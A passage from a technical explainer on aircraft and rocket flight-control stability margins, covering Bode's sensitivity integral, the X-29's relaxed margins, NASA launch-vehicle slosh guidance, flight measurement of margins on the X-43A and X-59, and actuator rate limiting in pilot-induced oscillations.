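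best phase margin = arctan√(1/(aτ) − 1) − √(aτ(1 − aτ)) × (180°/π).

Only the product aτ matters. An airframe that diverges twice as fast can tolerate only half the delay.

| aτ | Best phase margin | Total delay if a = 6 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64.6° | 8 ms |
| 0.10 | 54.4° | 17 ms |
| 0.163 | 45° | 27 ms |
| 0.20 | 40.5° | 33 ms |
| 0.306 | 30° | 51 ms |
| 0.50 | 16.4° | 83 ms |
| 1.00 | 0° | 167 ms |

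A 45-degree phase margin therefore requires aτ to be at most about 0.163. If the airframe diverges at 6 radians per second, the total delay from the sensors, filters, computer and actuators can be at most about 27 milliseconds. The earlier example had a = 2 and a delay of 0.1 seconds, so aτ was 0.2. That aircraft could have 8.6 dB of gain margin in both directions, but no value of K would give it a 45-degree phase margin.

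The formula assumes that the designer can choose only K. Designers can also add a lead network, a filter that advances the phase near the crossover frequency. This helps, but it also raises the gain at high frequencies, where the structure vibrates and the model is least reliable. Finding a limit that applies to every controller requires a more general result.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

The sensitivity function, S = 1/(1 + L), is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance. If |S| is 0.1 at some frequency, feedback reduces the effect to a tenth, and if |S| is 2, feedback doubles it. Since |1 + L| is the Nyquist curve's distance from −1, a large peak in |S| means that the curve passes close to −1 and the loop is close to instability.

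Bode's integral fixes the total of the logarithm of S over all frequencies:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles of L).

Each unstable pole corresponds to a motion that grows by itself, and the pole's real part is the growth rate. The equation holds for every controller that stabilizes the loop, as long as L has at least two more poles than zeros, so that it falls off fast enough at high frequencies.

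The logarithm of the sensitivity is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces the effect of disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If L has no unstable poles, the negative and positive areas are equal, so reducing sensitivity at one frequency increases it at others. If the airframe diverges at 6 radians per second, the positive area must exceed the negative area by 6π, or about 18.8, and no controller can reduce that difference. In *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move it but never get rid of it.

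The Bode integral alone does not rule out a good margin, because a designer could in principle spread the increase in sensitivity thinly over an infinite range of frequencies. But Stein argued that real hardware follows its model only up to some frequency, which he called the available bandwidth. Above that frequency, engineers can count on the loop gain being small but not on its exact value, so they have to fit nearly all the increase below it.

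To estimate the resulting peak, Stein assumed a simple shape for S. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, the limit of good performance, stays flat up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ, and equals one after that. For a single unstable pole p, the integral then gives

peak sensitivity = exp[(πp + Ω₁) / Ωₐ].

A sensitivity peak of M guarantees a phase margin of at least 2·arcsin(1/(2M)). Guaranteeing 45 degrees requires a peak of no more than about 1.31, while a peak of 2 is enough to guarantee a 6 dB margin against added gain.

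When a person balances a stick on a hand, a shorter stick falls faster, and a one-foot stick diverges at nearly 6 radians per second. Stein put the available bandwidth of a human at about 10 to 15 radians per second. With those values, the sensitivity peak rises steeply once the stick is shorter than a foot and a half, which is about where people start to find balancing it difficult.

### The X-29

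Grumman built two X-29 research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Their centre of lift was ahead of their centre of gravity, so when the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. The static margin, which is that offset as a share of the wing's chord, was nearly −40 percent, according to *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986). Two earlier unstable test aircraft had static margins of only −5 and −8 percent.

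At the highest aerodynamic pressure, a deviation in the X-29's pitch doubled in 140 milliseconds, a growth rate of about 5 radians per second. Stein used a slightly faster rate of 6. Flying such an aircraft by hand would be like balancing a one-foot stick.

The designers wanted the usual military margins of 6 dB and 45 degrees. Several teams tried to reach them with then-current optimization methods and argued for years about what the others were doing wrong. Stein later put p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 into the formula and got a peak of about 1.75. The best phase margin he found for a realistic loop of this shape was 35 degrees. Guaranteeing 45 degrees would have required an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second, about twice the aircraft's 40.

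According to Stein, the X-29 flew only because "special specification relief was granted". He does not say who granted it or what values replaced 6 dB and 45 degrees. The Air Force, NASA and the defence research agency DARPA jointly sponsored the aircraft, so one or more of them presumably made the decision.

The margins of the finished control system are easier to establish. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer (2025) rebuilt NASA's detailed linear models of the X-29 at three flight conditions, for both the aircraft's normal digital controls and its analogue backup.

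| Flight condition | Controls | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Peak sensitivity | Gain margins | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26, 4,000 ft | Digital | 1.51 | 1.3 | −9.6 and +13.5 dB | 49.2° |
| Mach 0.26, 4,000 ft | Backup | 1.52 | 1.3 | −6.6 and +20.1 dB | 45.6° |
| Mach 0.70, 20,000 ft | Digital | 2.86 | 1.8 | −8.6 and +8.1 dB | 45.0° |
| Mach 0.70, 20,000 ft | Backup | 3.05 | 1.7 | −8.0 and +9.7 dB | 39.2° |
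| Mach 0.90, 8,000 ft | Digital | 5.12 | 2.7 | −6.8 and +5.0 dB | 35.0° |
| Mach 0.90, 8,000 ft | Backup | 5.18 | 2.0 | −4.3 and +6.4 dB | 35.4° |

At Mach 0.90, both X-29 systems fell about 10 degrees short of the required phase margin, and each also missed the 6 dB gain margin in one direction. These margins still exceeded the minimum of 3 dB and 22.5 degrees that MIL-F-9490D sets when a contractor derives margins from expected errors. The X-29 was well outside the standard table, but the specification's alternative procedure could perhaps have allowed its margins.

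Gera reports that in the first seven months of flight tests, the measured margins were within 1.5 dB and 3 degrees of the predicted ones and "close to design goals". If the error stayed that small at Mach 0.90, a predicted phase margin of 35 degrees would mean an actual margin of at least 32. But the team had not yet explored the most critical parts of the flight envelope, so the early results did not show whether the predictions would hold there.

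In *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft*, Bosworth and Cox (1989) explain that the X-29A's designers initially favoured stability and robustness over handling because the aircraft was so unstable and its models so uncertain. Once flight tests had confirmed or corrected the models, engineers could use them to fine-tune the controls.

### How far Stein's argument goes

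Grauer agreed with Stein's figure of 40 radians per second but disagreed that it came from fuselage bending and the flight computer's sampling rate. According to NASA's documents, the first structural vibrations began at about 70 radians per second, and the computer was fast enough. The slowest part was the actuator, whose response began to fall off at 20.2 radians per second. For slow signals, that lag alone acts like a delay of about 50 milliseconds, nearly twice the 27 milliseconds in the earlier calculation.

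In the Mach 0.70 backup model, the pitch sensor and structural filters cut the phase margin from 40.1 to 25.2 degrees, and the designers added a lead network that brought it back to 39.2 degrees. The network also raised the effective available bandwidth from about 16 to 40 radians per second. So the available bandwidth depends partly on the controller, although Stein had treated it as fixed by the hardware.

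This weakens Stein's claim that a quick calculation at the start would have prevented the teams' arguments. An engineer who knew only the actuator might have used 20 radians per second, and the formula would then have predicted a peak of 3.0 and guaranteed only 19 degrees of phase margin. The engineer would have reached the right conclusion, but from a figure that was far too pessimistic.

Bode's integral limits how far the whole curve can stay from −1, but it does not by itself prove that no X-29 controller could have had a phase margin of 45 degrees. A low peak guarantees a good phase margin, but one is still possible with a high peak, because the curve may come closest to −1 at a frequency other than crossover. The Mach 0.70 digital model has a peak of 1.8, slightly worse than Stein's 1.75, and still has a phase margin of 45.0 degrees.

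Some of the shortfall in margin came from a choice about performance. At Mach 0.90, the digital system had a peak sensitivity of 2.7 and the backup had 2.0, with almost the same airframe. The digital system had a higher crossover frequency and kept errors small over a wider range of frequencies, so it had to amplify errors more over the narrower range that remained.

Stein suggested that an aircraft's available bandwidth should be at least ten times its unstable pole. For the X-29, the ratio was less than seven. Even a ratio of ten guarantees only about 40 degrees of phase margin if Ω₁ is 3 and Ωₐ is 40, so the rule is more useful as an early warning than as a way to meet the military table. Grauer took a similar view of the whole method and still preferred detailed models and simulations for setting limits.

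The X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic research aircraft, had the same difficulty. In its worst condition, it diverges at about 3.1 radians per second, roughly half the X-29's rate, but its structure begins to vibrate at about 33 radians per second, also roughly half the X-29's figure. The project began with the usual military margins and then lowered them, reasoning that they are meant to cover an aircraft's whole life cycle and the X-59 has a much narrower mission. That is consistent with Townsend and Raymond's list of what margins absorb, which includes years of wear and small modifications. Grauer's maps of the flight envelope show margins of roughly 5 to 6 dB and 40 degrees over large areas, with some lower pockets, and he judged them adequate.

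### Margins for rockets

A rocket balances on its engines like a stick on a hand. It is also long and flexible, and most of its weight at lift-off is liquid that can slosh. NASA's 2022 technical bulletin *Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reduction Considerations* sets out the accepted margins and what to do when a design falls short of them.

| Motion | Nominal model | Dispersed analysis |
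|---|---|---|
| Whole vehicle, treated as rigid | 6 dB, 30° | 3 dB, 20° |
| Bending, gain-stabilized | 12 dB | 6 dB |
| Bending, phase-stabilized | 45° | 30° |

A dispersed analysis repeats the calculation over the expected spread of weights, frequencies, aerodynamic forces and other parameters. A rocket that just meets the nominal values can lose 3 dB of gain margin and 10 degrees of phase margin to that spread and still pass. The remaining 3 dB and 20 degrees are for errors the engineers did not include in the analysis. In MIL-F-9490D's table, a single number covers both the spread and these errors.

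Designers may phase-stabilize a slow bending mode instead of keeping its loop gain low, but only if they know the mode well. Phase stabilization means timing the engine's response so that it damps the vibration.

The 30-degree phase margin target for rockets is lower than the one for aircraft, but it is more consistent with a 6 dB gain margin. A Nyquist curve that stays at least 0.5 from −1 has at least 6 dB of margin against added gain and 29 degrees of phase margin, so the two rocket targets correspond to nearly the same circle around −1.

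NASA's *Flying Through Periods of Instability* describes a 2010 study of how fuel sloshing in the Orion spacecraft's service module would affect Ares I, the rocket meant to launch Orion. Standard design methods had not produced a controller with both enough margin and enough performance, so NASA investigated how earlier programs had handled such cases.

The 2022 bulletin asks for four kinds of additional work when a design misses the usual margins:

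- **Physics.** Engineers analyse the motion that causes the problem and check that rules of thumb, linear models, nonlinear simulations and flight data agree.
- **Sensitivity.** They vary the parameters to see which ones move the margins, in both frequency-response calculations and simulated flights.
- **Consequences.** They simulate severe cases to find out what would happen if the motion did become unstable.
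- **Alternatives.** They try other controllers and show that the chosen one balances the vehicle's overall risk appropriately.

NASA may accept lower margins after a successful flight if tests have also validated the model. The same shortfall would need stronger justification early in a program.

### Crewed rockets and sloshing fuel

Dennehy, VanZwieten and Wall (2022), in *Treatment of Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reductions for Crewed Missions*, work through such a case for rockets that carry people. Sloshing fuel swings from side to side rather like a pendulum and pushes on the rocket. The sensors detect the motion, and the engines swivel in response, which can make the fuel swing further. Baffles, which are rings fixed inside the tank, take energy out of the motion but add weight.

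Dennehy and colleagues found no conclusive case of NASA letting a crewed Saturn or Shuttle fly with unstable propellant slosh. The S-IV, an uncrewed Saturn stage, had low and even negative margins for liquid hydrogen slosh. Engineers added baffles and a slosh deflector before the S-IV's successor carried a crew. The nominal phase margin for the rigid-body motion of crewed rockets had always been at least 30 degrees.

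A negative margin for slosh may be less dangerous than it sounds. The amplitude of a 0.5 Hz slosh mode with damping of −0.2 percent of critical would take about 110 seconds to double. If the rocket passed through the unstable conditions in 40 seconds, the amplitude would grow by only 29 percent. By comparison, the X-29's pitch deviation would double seven times in one second. Dennehy and colleagues accept that a rocket may be able to fly through a period of instability if the motion takes longer to double than the period lasts, any steady oscillation stays manageable, and engineers have studied the sensitivities and severe cases with a good enough model.

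To simulate severe sloshing, engineers can start with the fuel already swinging, or command the rocket to turn one way and then the other by 0.5 to 3 degrees. They then check the loads, the engine movements, the acceleration felt by the crew and how close the rocket comes to an abort. Sometimes a command large enough to produce dangerous sloshing would trigger an abort anyway because of the rocket's overall motion.

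Analysis can also make a slosh problem look worse. Each tank may appear stable under single-tank rules of thumb, while a model with both tanks shows an instability. Similarly, the spinning satellite looked robust until both of its loops changed. The rocket's bending can reduce the slosh margin further.

A successful flight is only weak evidence that slosh margins are adequate. The flight may not have disturbed the fuel enough to reveal an instability, and friction in the engine actuators can hide a small one. Dennehy and colleagues conclude that flight data usually cannot show what the slosh margins are. They therefore want every program to report its margins with slosh included, since a report that leaves it out can hide the risk from managers.

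### Arbitrary numbers or a trigger for scrutiny

One interpretation of these exceptions is that the required values are arbitrary. The X-29 flew with a phase margin of about 35 degrees at Mach 0.90, rockets carry people with a target of 30 degrees, and the requirement was relaxed for both research aircraft once the designers found that they could not meet it. If a phase margin below 45 degrees were unsafe, these vehicles should have had more trouble.

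However, the X-29 record is too short to support much of that argument. The two aircraft made 374 flights without a loss. At 95 percent confidence, that is consistent with a loss rate as high as one aircraft every 125 flights, which no air force would accept in a fleet. The test pilots also approached difficult conditions gradually, and the aircraft did not accumulate decades of wear and modifications.

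The alternative is to require additional analysis before approving a design that misses the margin, and to use the ordinary process for the rest. The exact value then matters less, because either 40 or 50 degrees would still separate routine designs from unusual ones. However, a value set too high would produce so many exceptions that reviewers might stop taking them seriously.

NASA's four analyses fit this interpretation well, but the X-29 fits it less well. The contractor and an independent government team did more analysis, simulation and testing of its control system than similar programs did, and any unexplained difference between flight and prediction was enough to halt the expansion of the flight envelope. But Gera attributes the extra work to how critical the control system was. The teams would probably have done most of it even if the aircraft had met the usual 45-degree phase margin.

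For crewed rockets, the trigger was also less reliable in practice than the 2022 bulletin might suggest. Dennehy and colleagues found that NASA had no agency-wide standard for launch vehicle flight control, and that the guidelines for its commercial crew program listed the usual margins but did not firmly require them or explain how to handle a shortfall. They recommended that NASA write a standard with actual requirements and make programs document the technical case for any departure. A companion bulletin on slosh (NASA, 2022) advises running automated severe cases even when the linear margins look fine.

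The trigger interpretation is better supported, but it can make an exception look safer than it is. Additional analysis can show that a known problem has mild consequences, but it cannot test for a source of delay that nobody has thought of. Dennehy and colleagues note that such "unknown unknowns" play a key part in many flight failures. A rocket approved with 20 degrees of nominal phase margin after a thorough study still has 10 degrees less than the usual 30 to absorb an unforeseen delay.

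## How margins are measured on the ground and in flight

Engineers first calculate an aircraft's margins from a model, then test the control system on the ground, and then measure some of the margins in flight. Under MIL-F-9490D, contractors should verify numerical requirements by test where feasible, but testing stability margins often isn't feasible. Townsend and Raymond expected contractors to rely on analysis for phase margins at every frequency and for gain margins at high frequencies, so the tests mainly show whether the analysis is reliable.

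### Breaking the loop in the model

An aircraft's response changes with its speed, altitude and loading, so engineers choose a set of flight conditions and build a linear model of small movements around steady flight for each one. The model includes the airframe, actuators, sensors, filters and computing delay. They cut one signal path in the model, leave the others closed, calculate the open-loop response L and read off the margins. They repeat this for every path at each condition.

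The measured margin depends on where engineers cut the loop. Suppose that a gyroscope and an accelerometer both send signals to the elevator, and that at some frequency the gyroscope contributes −0.3 to the open-loop response L and the accelerometer −0.2. A cut at the elevator command interrupts both signals, so L is −0.5 and the gain margin is 6 dB. If engineers cut only the gyroscope signal, the accelerometer loop stays closed, so L is −0.3/(1 − 0.2), or −0.375, and the margin is 8.5 dB. If they cut only the accelerometer signal, the margin is 10.9 dB.

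Tests under MIL-F-9490D cover one sensor's path at a time, so a contractor could report gain margins of 8.5 and 10.9 dB for this system even though doubling the elevator's effectiveness would bring it to the edge of instability. NASA engineers now commonly check margins with the loop cut at the commands to the control surfaces, and again with it cut at the sensor outputs.

Contractors who rely on such calculations have to state their main assumptions and set tolerances on the predictions. They also have to show that their methods are conservative, normally by citing earlier comparisons with flight, wind tunnel or ground data.

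### Shaking the aircraft on the ground

Much of the early testing takes place on an "iron bird", a full-scale rig that holds the real actuators, linkages and hydraulics while a computer simulates the aircraft's motion. Engineers can safely drive the rig to instability, but its own structure can mislead them. On the C-5A transport's iron bird, the aileron system showed unacceptably low damping. The engineers suspected slack in the rig's attachment points, so they left the design alone until they had some experience with the aircraft. The aileron actuators were poorly damped on the aircraft too, because bending of the structure at the aileron hinge fed back into them. A new linkage fixed the problem.

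Before the first flight, engineers test the aircraft itself for the 6 dB gain margin required at zero airspeed. They switch on the control system, vibrate the structure, especially near the sensors, and double the loop gain. The loop passes if the vibration still dies out. The structural frequencies of interest start at about 2 to 5 Hz on large aircraft and about 8 to 12 Hz on small ones.

These tests have revealed problems that a designer could easily leave out of a model. An experimental ride control system on the B-52 failed the 6 dB test because its gain was too high at 40 to 50 Hz, and engineers added a filter. On the C-5A, a 17 Hz vibration involved the airframe, the rotation of the inboard elevator and the rack holding the pitch augmentation computer. The engineers stiffened the rack and changed the filters.

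An adequate margin on the ground does not guarantee one in flight, because ground tests leave aerodynamic forces out of the loop. The YF-17 fighter had an adequate roll gain margin in its ground tests, but further analysis predicted that the roll control system could destabilize a wing bending mode at about 7 Hz at some flight conditions. The test team therefore set the roll gain to 30 percent of normal, a reduction of 10.5 dB, for a flight at Mach 0.8 and 15,000 feet. Even so, the wingtips oscillated at 7 Hz with very little damping, and at full gain they might well have gone unstable. New filters solved the problem.

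NASA's X-59 went through a similar sequence. According to NASA, engineers loaded the structure in a proof test in early 2022 and attached shakers to parts of the aircraft in 2023. In a third test, a computer moved the control surfaces to find out how the structure and control system affected each other. Aerospace America dates this structural coupling test to March 2024 and reports that engineers used the results to update their models of the flexible aircraft.

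### Small and large movements give different margins

Engineers also test for limit cycles on the ground. They close the loop through the real actuators and a simple simulation of the aerodynamics, then raise the gain and record the size of the oscillation that develops.

Slack and friction delay small movements the most, so a loop can be unstable for very small movements. An oscillation then grows until the slack matters less, and settles at a steady size. As the gain rises, this steady oscillation gets larger, slowly at first, then sharply as the loop approaches the limit that linear theory predicts.

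Actuator speed limits large movements. An actuator that can move a surface at 100 degrees per second can follow a 5 Hz sine wave only up to an amplitude of 3.2 degrees. If the computer commands more, the surface lags behind, which reduces phase margin. Townsend and Raymond report that sharp raps on the control stick can start a large oscillation at a significantly lower gain than the one at which small movements diverge. A loop with 6 dB of margin for small movements may therefore have less for large ones. They advise engineers to allow for this when setting the limits within which pilots may fly.

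### Recovering L without cutting the loop

Nobody cuts a stabilizing loop on a flying aircraft to measure it, since an unstable airframe would diverge. Instead, the flight computer adds a test signal w to the command at one point in the loop and records the signals on either side of that point. Let u be the signal arriving there and x the signal leaving, so that x = u + w. The signal x then travels round the loop and arrives back as u, with its sign reversed by the feedback. So u = −Lx, and

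L = −u / x.

Engineers evaluate this at each frequency using the Fourier transforms of the recordings, which give the size and phase of each sine wave in them. The ratio x/w is the sensitivity function S from the discussion of Bode's integral, so they can also use L = 1/S − 1, which Grauer gives.

The autopilot with margins of 6 dB and 45 degrees shows how this works. Suppose the computer injects a sine wave of 1 degree per second into its roll-rate command:

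| Test frequency | Size of x | Size of u | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 Hz | 1.31 deg/s | 1.31 deg/s | u leads x by 45° | phase margin 45° |
| 2.5 Hz | 2 deg/s | 1 deg/s | u and x in step | gain margin 2, or 6 dB |

At 1.25 Hz the two signals are the same size, so this is the crossover frequency, and the angle between them is the phase margin. At 2.5 Hz they are in phase, so L is −0.5, and the gain could double before the loop became unstable. The autopilot stays stable while the engineers measure these margins.

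Measuring L this way also avoids a limitation of raising the gain, which reveals only the margin of the first mode to go unstable. But the test signal must contain the frequencies of interest and be large enough for the sensors to detect the response.

Gusts and sensor noise also appear in the recordings. A common check is the coherence between the input and output of a measurement,

γ² = |Gxy|² / (Gxx Gyy),

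where Gxx and Gyy are the averaged power of the two signals at a given frequency and Gxy is their averaged cross-spectrum, which measures what they have in common. A coherence of 1 means that a linear response to the input accounts for all of the output. At 0.8 it accounts for 80 percent, and the rest comes from noise, nonlinearity or other inputs.

### Shortening the test

The traditional test signal is a frequency sweep, a sine wave whose frequency gradually rises. The pilot often produces it by moving the stick back and forth faster and faster. The sweep takes a long time, the aircraft has to hold the same flight condition throughout, and engineers have to repeat the test for pitch, roll and yaw. Bosworth and Burken (1997), in *Tailored Excitation for Multivariable Stability-Margin Measurement Applied to the X-31A Nonlinear Simulation*, identified this as a shortcoming for flight at high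 angles of attack and hypersonic speeds, and tried a shorter signal in simulation.

Their alternative, now usually called a multisine, adds many sine waves together. Each control loop can have its own set of frequencies, so engineers can excite several loops at the same time and still tell the responses apart. Engineers stagger the waves because if they all peaked together, the control surfaces would have to make large, sudden movements.

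In *Frequency Response Estimation for Multiple Aircraft Control Loops*, Grauer used a single 60-second manoeuvre in a simulation of the X-59 to identify the airframe's own response, the response to the pilot, and the responses of the loops when cut at the actuators and at the sensors.

### Predicted and measured margins on the X-43A

The X-43A needed a short margin test more than most aircraft because it never stayed at one Mach number for long. A rocket carried the unpiloted, 12-foot research vehicle to hypersonic speed to test a scramjet engine. After the engine test, the vehicle slowed steadily as it glided down to the Pacific.

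*Tailored Excitation for Frequency Response Measurement Applied to the X-43A Flight Vehicle* (Baumann, 2007) describes how NASA measured the vehicle's margins during the descents of its second and third flights, in March and November 2004. The flight computer injected multisines into the elevator, aileron and rudder loops as the vehicle passed through successive whole Mach numbers. Each loop's signal contained 35 frequencies between about 0.2 and 6.8 Hz, interleaved with those of the other loops. Around 1 Hz, for example, the aileron signal contained 0.95 Hz, the elevator signal 1.02 Hz and the rudder signal 1.08 Hz. Engineers limited each signal to 50 degrees per second, about half the actuators' maximum rate, to leave the rest for steering.

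The table compares the margins from flight with the predictions of the linear models.

| Loop | Second flight, Mach 5 to 2 | Third flight, Mach 8 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elevator | Within 1.6 dB and 5°, but 6° to 16° apart in phase at Mach 2 | Up to 2.5 dB apart and within 2° from Mach 8 to Mach 5 |
| Aileron | Up to 1.4 dB and 10° apart, rising to 4.25 dB and 12° at Mach 2 | About 2.5 dB and 7° apart at Mach 7, closer at Mach 5 |
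| Rudder | No valid measurement | Generally within 2.5 dB, but nearly 6 dB apart at Mach 8 |

An error of 1.6 dB means the gain differs from the model by about 20 percent, and an error of 2.5 dB means it differs by about a third. These are good predictions for an unusual vehicle at such speeds, and many of the errors were harmless because the margins were larger than predicted. This was true of all the aileron margins on the second flight and of the elevator's gain margins between Mach 8 and Mach 5 on the third flight.

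The errors were larger at Mach 2, when the vehicle was slowing toward the speed of sound and its aerodynamics were changing quickly. The elevator's predicted phase margin varied by as much as 10 degrees between the start and end of the manoeuvre, so no single predicted value could have matched the measurement.

The nearly 6 dB error in the rudder loop probably had a different cause. On the third flight, air began flowing through the engine after its inlet door had closed, and nobody could identify how. The models could not represent this flow, and Baumann believed it caused the poor match at Mach 8. If so, one unmodelled event produced an error about as large as the 6 dB margin in the standard. The error would have been dangerous only in one direction and only in a loop with little margin, but no designer could have found it by varying the model's parameters.

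The rudder measurement failed altogether on the second flight. Exciting the rudder and ailerons together spoiled the rudder response, even though the two excitations used different frequencies, and Baumann could not explain why. Simulations had revealed the problem a few months before the flight, too late to fix it. For the third flight, engineers excited the rudder and ailerons at alternate Mach numbers, and the rudder data improved. The analysis still gave an infinite phase margin for the rudder because it did not find the crossover, which was near the bottom of the tested frequency range.

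Because of that fix, engineers never had valid aileron and rudder measurements at the same flight condition, so they could not calculate a multi-loop margin from either flight. These tests would not have found a weakness in the X-43A like that of the spinning satellite, where each loop looks robust by itself.

### Clearing the next test point

On a piloted aircraft, engineers want to know the margins during the flight so they can decide whether to go faster. They start at conditions where the predicted margins are large and work toward conditions where they are small, comparing the measured and predicted margins at each step.

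Suppose the predicted gain margin is 9 dB at 300 knots, 8 dB at 350 and 7 dB at 400. If the team measures 8.4 dB at 300 knots and 7 dB at 350, the model's error has grown from 0.6 dB to 1 dB. If the error keeps growing at that rate, the margin at 400 knots will be about 5.6 dB, which is below the usual requirement. The team would probably stop to correct the model or take a smaller step in speed, even though the lowest margin it has measured is 7 dB.

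NASA did this on the X-29. *Dynamic stability and handling qualities tests on a highly augmented, statically unstable airplane* describes how engineers on the ground computed the aircraft's open-loop frequency response from telemetry while first clearing its flight envelope. The errors that Gera reported from the early flights, at most 1.5 dB and 3 degrees, are similar to those for the X-43A's elevator at its better test points. On the X-56A, a small unpiloted aircraft with flexible wings, engineers in the control room measured a 16 dB gain margin in the roll loop during one flight. The measurement agreed with the pre-flight model, which helped them move quickly to the next test point.

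In the most recent case, the X-59 flew at 290 knots and a little over 13,000 feet on its third flight, on 26 March 2026, and at 334 knots and 20,000 feet on its fourth, the next day, according to Aviation Week's *NASA's X-59 Returns To Flight After False Positive Cockpit Warning*. The plan was to clear the aircraft to Mach 1.5 and 60,000 feet, beyond the Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet at which it will fly over communities.

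By 21 August the aircraft had made 25 flights. NASA (2026) describes a "real-time digital twin" that compares flight data with simulated predictions, and lists the stability margin among the quantities that match closely. The team had seen no unexpected instability or excessive vibration, and had made only minor adjustments to the control software. NASA's announcement doesn't give the margins or the size of the differences between measured and predicted values.

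The aircraft reached its cruising speed and altitude fairly early, and much of the remaining work covered other parts of the envelope, including low and slow flight. In a conference presentation, NASA (2024) listed the aircraft's strong pitch instability at subsonic speeds among the aerodynamic challenges to its margins, so good agreement at Mach 1.4 would be weaker evidence than good agreement below Mach 1.

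### Conditions between the test points

A flight program can measure margins at only a few dozen combinations of speed, altitude and loading. Analysis has to cover the rest, including speeds at or near 1.15 times limit airspeed, which can't be tested because the aircraft isn't supposed to fly that fast.

Engineers tested the structure and limit cycles of the fly-by-wire F-4 on the ground, raising the pitch loop gain to 11 dB above nominal. In flight, the pitch axis still oscillated at 23 Hz, but only in sideslips to the right with the flaps and landing gear down, at 170 knots and 10,000 feet. The tailplane and the extended flaps both had a rotation mode at 23 Hz, and the pitch gyroscope was in the left wing root, just in front of a flap. A filter at 23 Hz stopped the oscillation, but the actuator still carried excessive oscillating loads in buffeting flight at high angles of attack, so the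 engineers had to install a deeper filter.

Fixing one mode can also expose another. On another aircraft that Townsend and Raymond describe, abrupt inputs during ground tests, such as lowering the landing gear, set off a 29 Hz vibration in the yaw axis. Engineers retuned a filter to suppress it, and a ground test correctly showed that this worked. But the retuned filter let through a 7 Hz bending vibration, which appeared only when the aircraft later flew fast at low altitude. The final design moved the filter to 7 Hz and relied on a separate lag to weaken the signal at 29 Hz.

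Schedules also limit testing. On the first production C-5A, engineers began ground frequency-response tests only after the eighth flight. They ran the tests because the aileron actuators had become unstable during the aircraft's built-in self-test.

### Using flight data to size the uncertainty

All these comparisons end in a judgement about whether the model is good enough. A NASA method for predicting flutter includes that judgement in the calculation by using the structured singular value, μ, with the size of the model errors taken from flight data.

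NASA Tech Briefs describes the version for aircraft with their control systems running. Engineers add several kinds of uncertainty to the nominal model:

- errors in the frequency and damping of the structural modes
- errors in the actuators, as a proportion of their response
- an additional error for dynamics that the model leaves out
- a change in dynamic pressure, the quantity that determines how hard the air pushes on the aircraft.

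They compare the model's predictions with accelerometer readings from flight and make the first three large enough for the uncertain model to account for the differences. They then calculate how far the dynamic pressure can change before any model in the resulting set becomes unstable.

As a simplified example, suppose a model predicts that the damping of a wing mode falls linearly from 3 percent at zero dynamic pressure to zero at 1,000 pounds per square foot, where flutter begins. An aircraft flying at 500 pounds per square foot then has a nominal margin of 500. The model predicts 1.5 percent damping at that point, but the measured damping is only 1 percent. If engineers allow for the same half-point error at every dynamic pressure, flutter could begin at 833 pounds per square foot, which reduces the margin to 333.

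A worse model leads to a smaller reported margin. A test team can also use the result directly, because a margin in dynamic pressure translates into speed and altitude, whereas a gain margin of 6 dB does not show how much faster or slower the aircraft may safely fly.

Martin Brenner and Rick Lind applied the method to NASA's F/A-18 High Alpha Research Vehicle, a fighter modified to fly at very high angles of attack, partly by deflecting its engine exhaust. Engineers had been concerned that low dynamic pressure could make it unstable at high altitude. The nominal model placed the nearest instability far outside the flight envelope. Once the model included the errors found in flight, that instability could be quite close to the envelope, and very little robustness remained at Mach 0.3 and 30,000 feet.

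That result does not mean that the aircraft was about to become unstable, because the calculation searches for the worst combination of errors in the allowed set, and the real aircraft may be nowhere near it. The set is also only as large as it needs to be to explain the flights already recorded. If the X-43A's engineers had sized their uncertainty from the second flight, it would not necessarily have covered the airflow through the engine on the third.

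## Oscillations and accidents that margins did not prevent

Gain and phase margins come from linear models, which leave out the limit on how fast a control surface can move. A loop that is very stable for small movements can therefore oscillate when the movements are large. The pilot also closes a loop by watching the nose and moving the stick, and the military margin table does not cover that loop.

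A pilot-induced oscillation is an unwanted oscillation that the pilot's own corrections sustain. *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995), published by AGARD, NATO's advisory group for aerospace research, reports that control surfaces moving at their top speed made the oscillation worse in every catastrophic case the speakers reviewed.

### How a slow surface adds lag

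If the computer commands a surface to follow a sine wave of amplitude A at a frequency of ω radians per second, the command's maximum speed is Aω. The surface follows the command exactly if the actuator's top speed R exceeds Aω.

If Aω is more than about 1.9 times R, the surface never catches up for long. It moves at full speed in one direction until it meets the command, then turns round and moves at full speed in the other. By the time they meet, the command has already passed its peak and is on its way back, so the surface always turns round late. Its motion is a zigzag with

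- an extra phase lag of arccos(πR / 2Aω)
- a gain of 4R / (πAω), counting only the part of the zigzag at the original frequency.

Together these form the describing function of the rate limit, a frequency response that depends on the size of the input as well as its frequency. The table shows it for an actuator with a top speed of 50 degrees per second and a command that repeats once a second.

| Size of command | Peak speed commanded | Extra phase lag | Equivalent delay | Change in gain |
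|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±8° | 50°/s | 0° | 0 s | 0 dB |
| ±16° | 100°/s | 38° | 0.11 s | −3.9 dB |
| ±24° | 150°/s | 58° | 0.16 s | −7.4 dB |
| ±32° | 200°/s | 67° | 0.19 s | −9.9 dB |

Doubling the command from 8 to 16 degrees uses up most of a 45-degree phase margin, an effect that engineers at the workshop called a cliff. Smaller commands give no warning of it, because the actuator adds no lag up to 8 degrees.

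In *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, Klyde (2022) works through both this zigzag approximation and an exact version, and applies them to an oscillation the X-15 rocket plane entered as its pilot flared for landing.

### A threshold in a loop with good margins

The surface also moves less than commanded, which lowers the loop gain and partly offsets the lag. The two formulas together show that a fully rate-limited loop can sustain an oscillation only at a frequency where the real part of L is −π²/8, or about −1.23, and where L lags by less than 180 degrees. In the wings-level autopilot from the earlier examples, the real part of L never falls below −0.79, so ailerons that were too slow would make it sluggish but would not make it oscillate.

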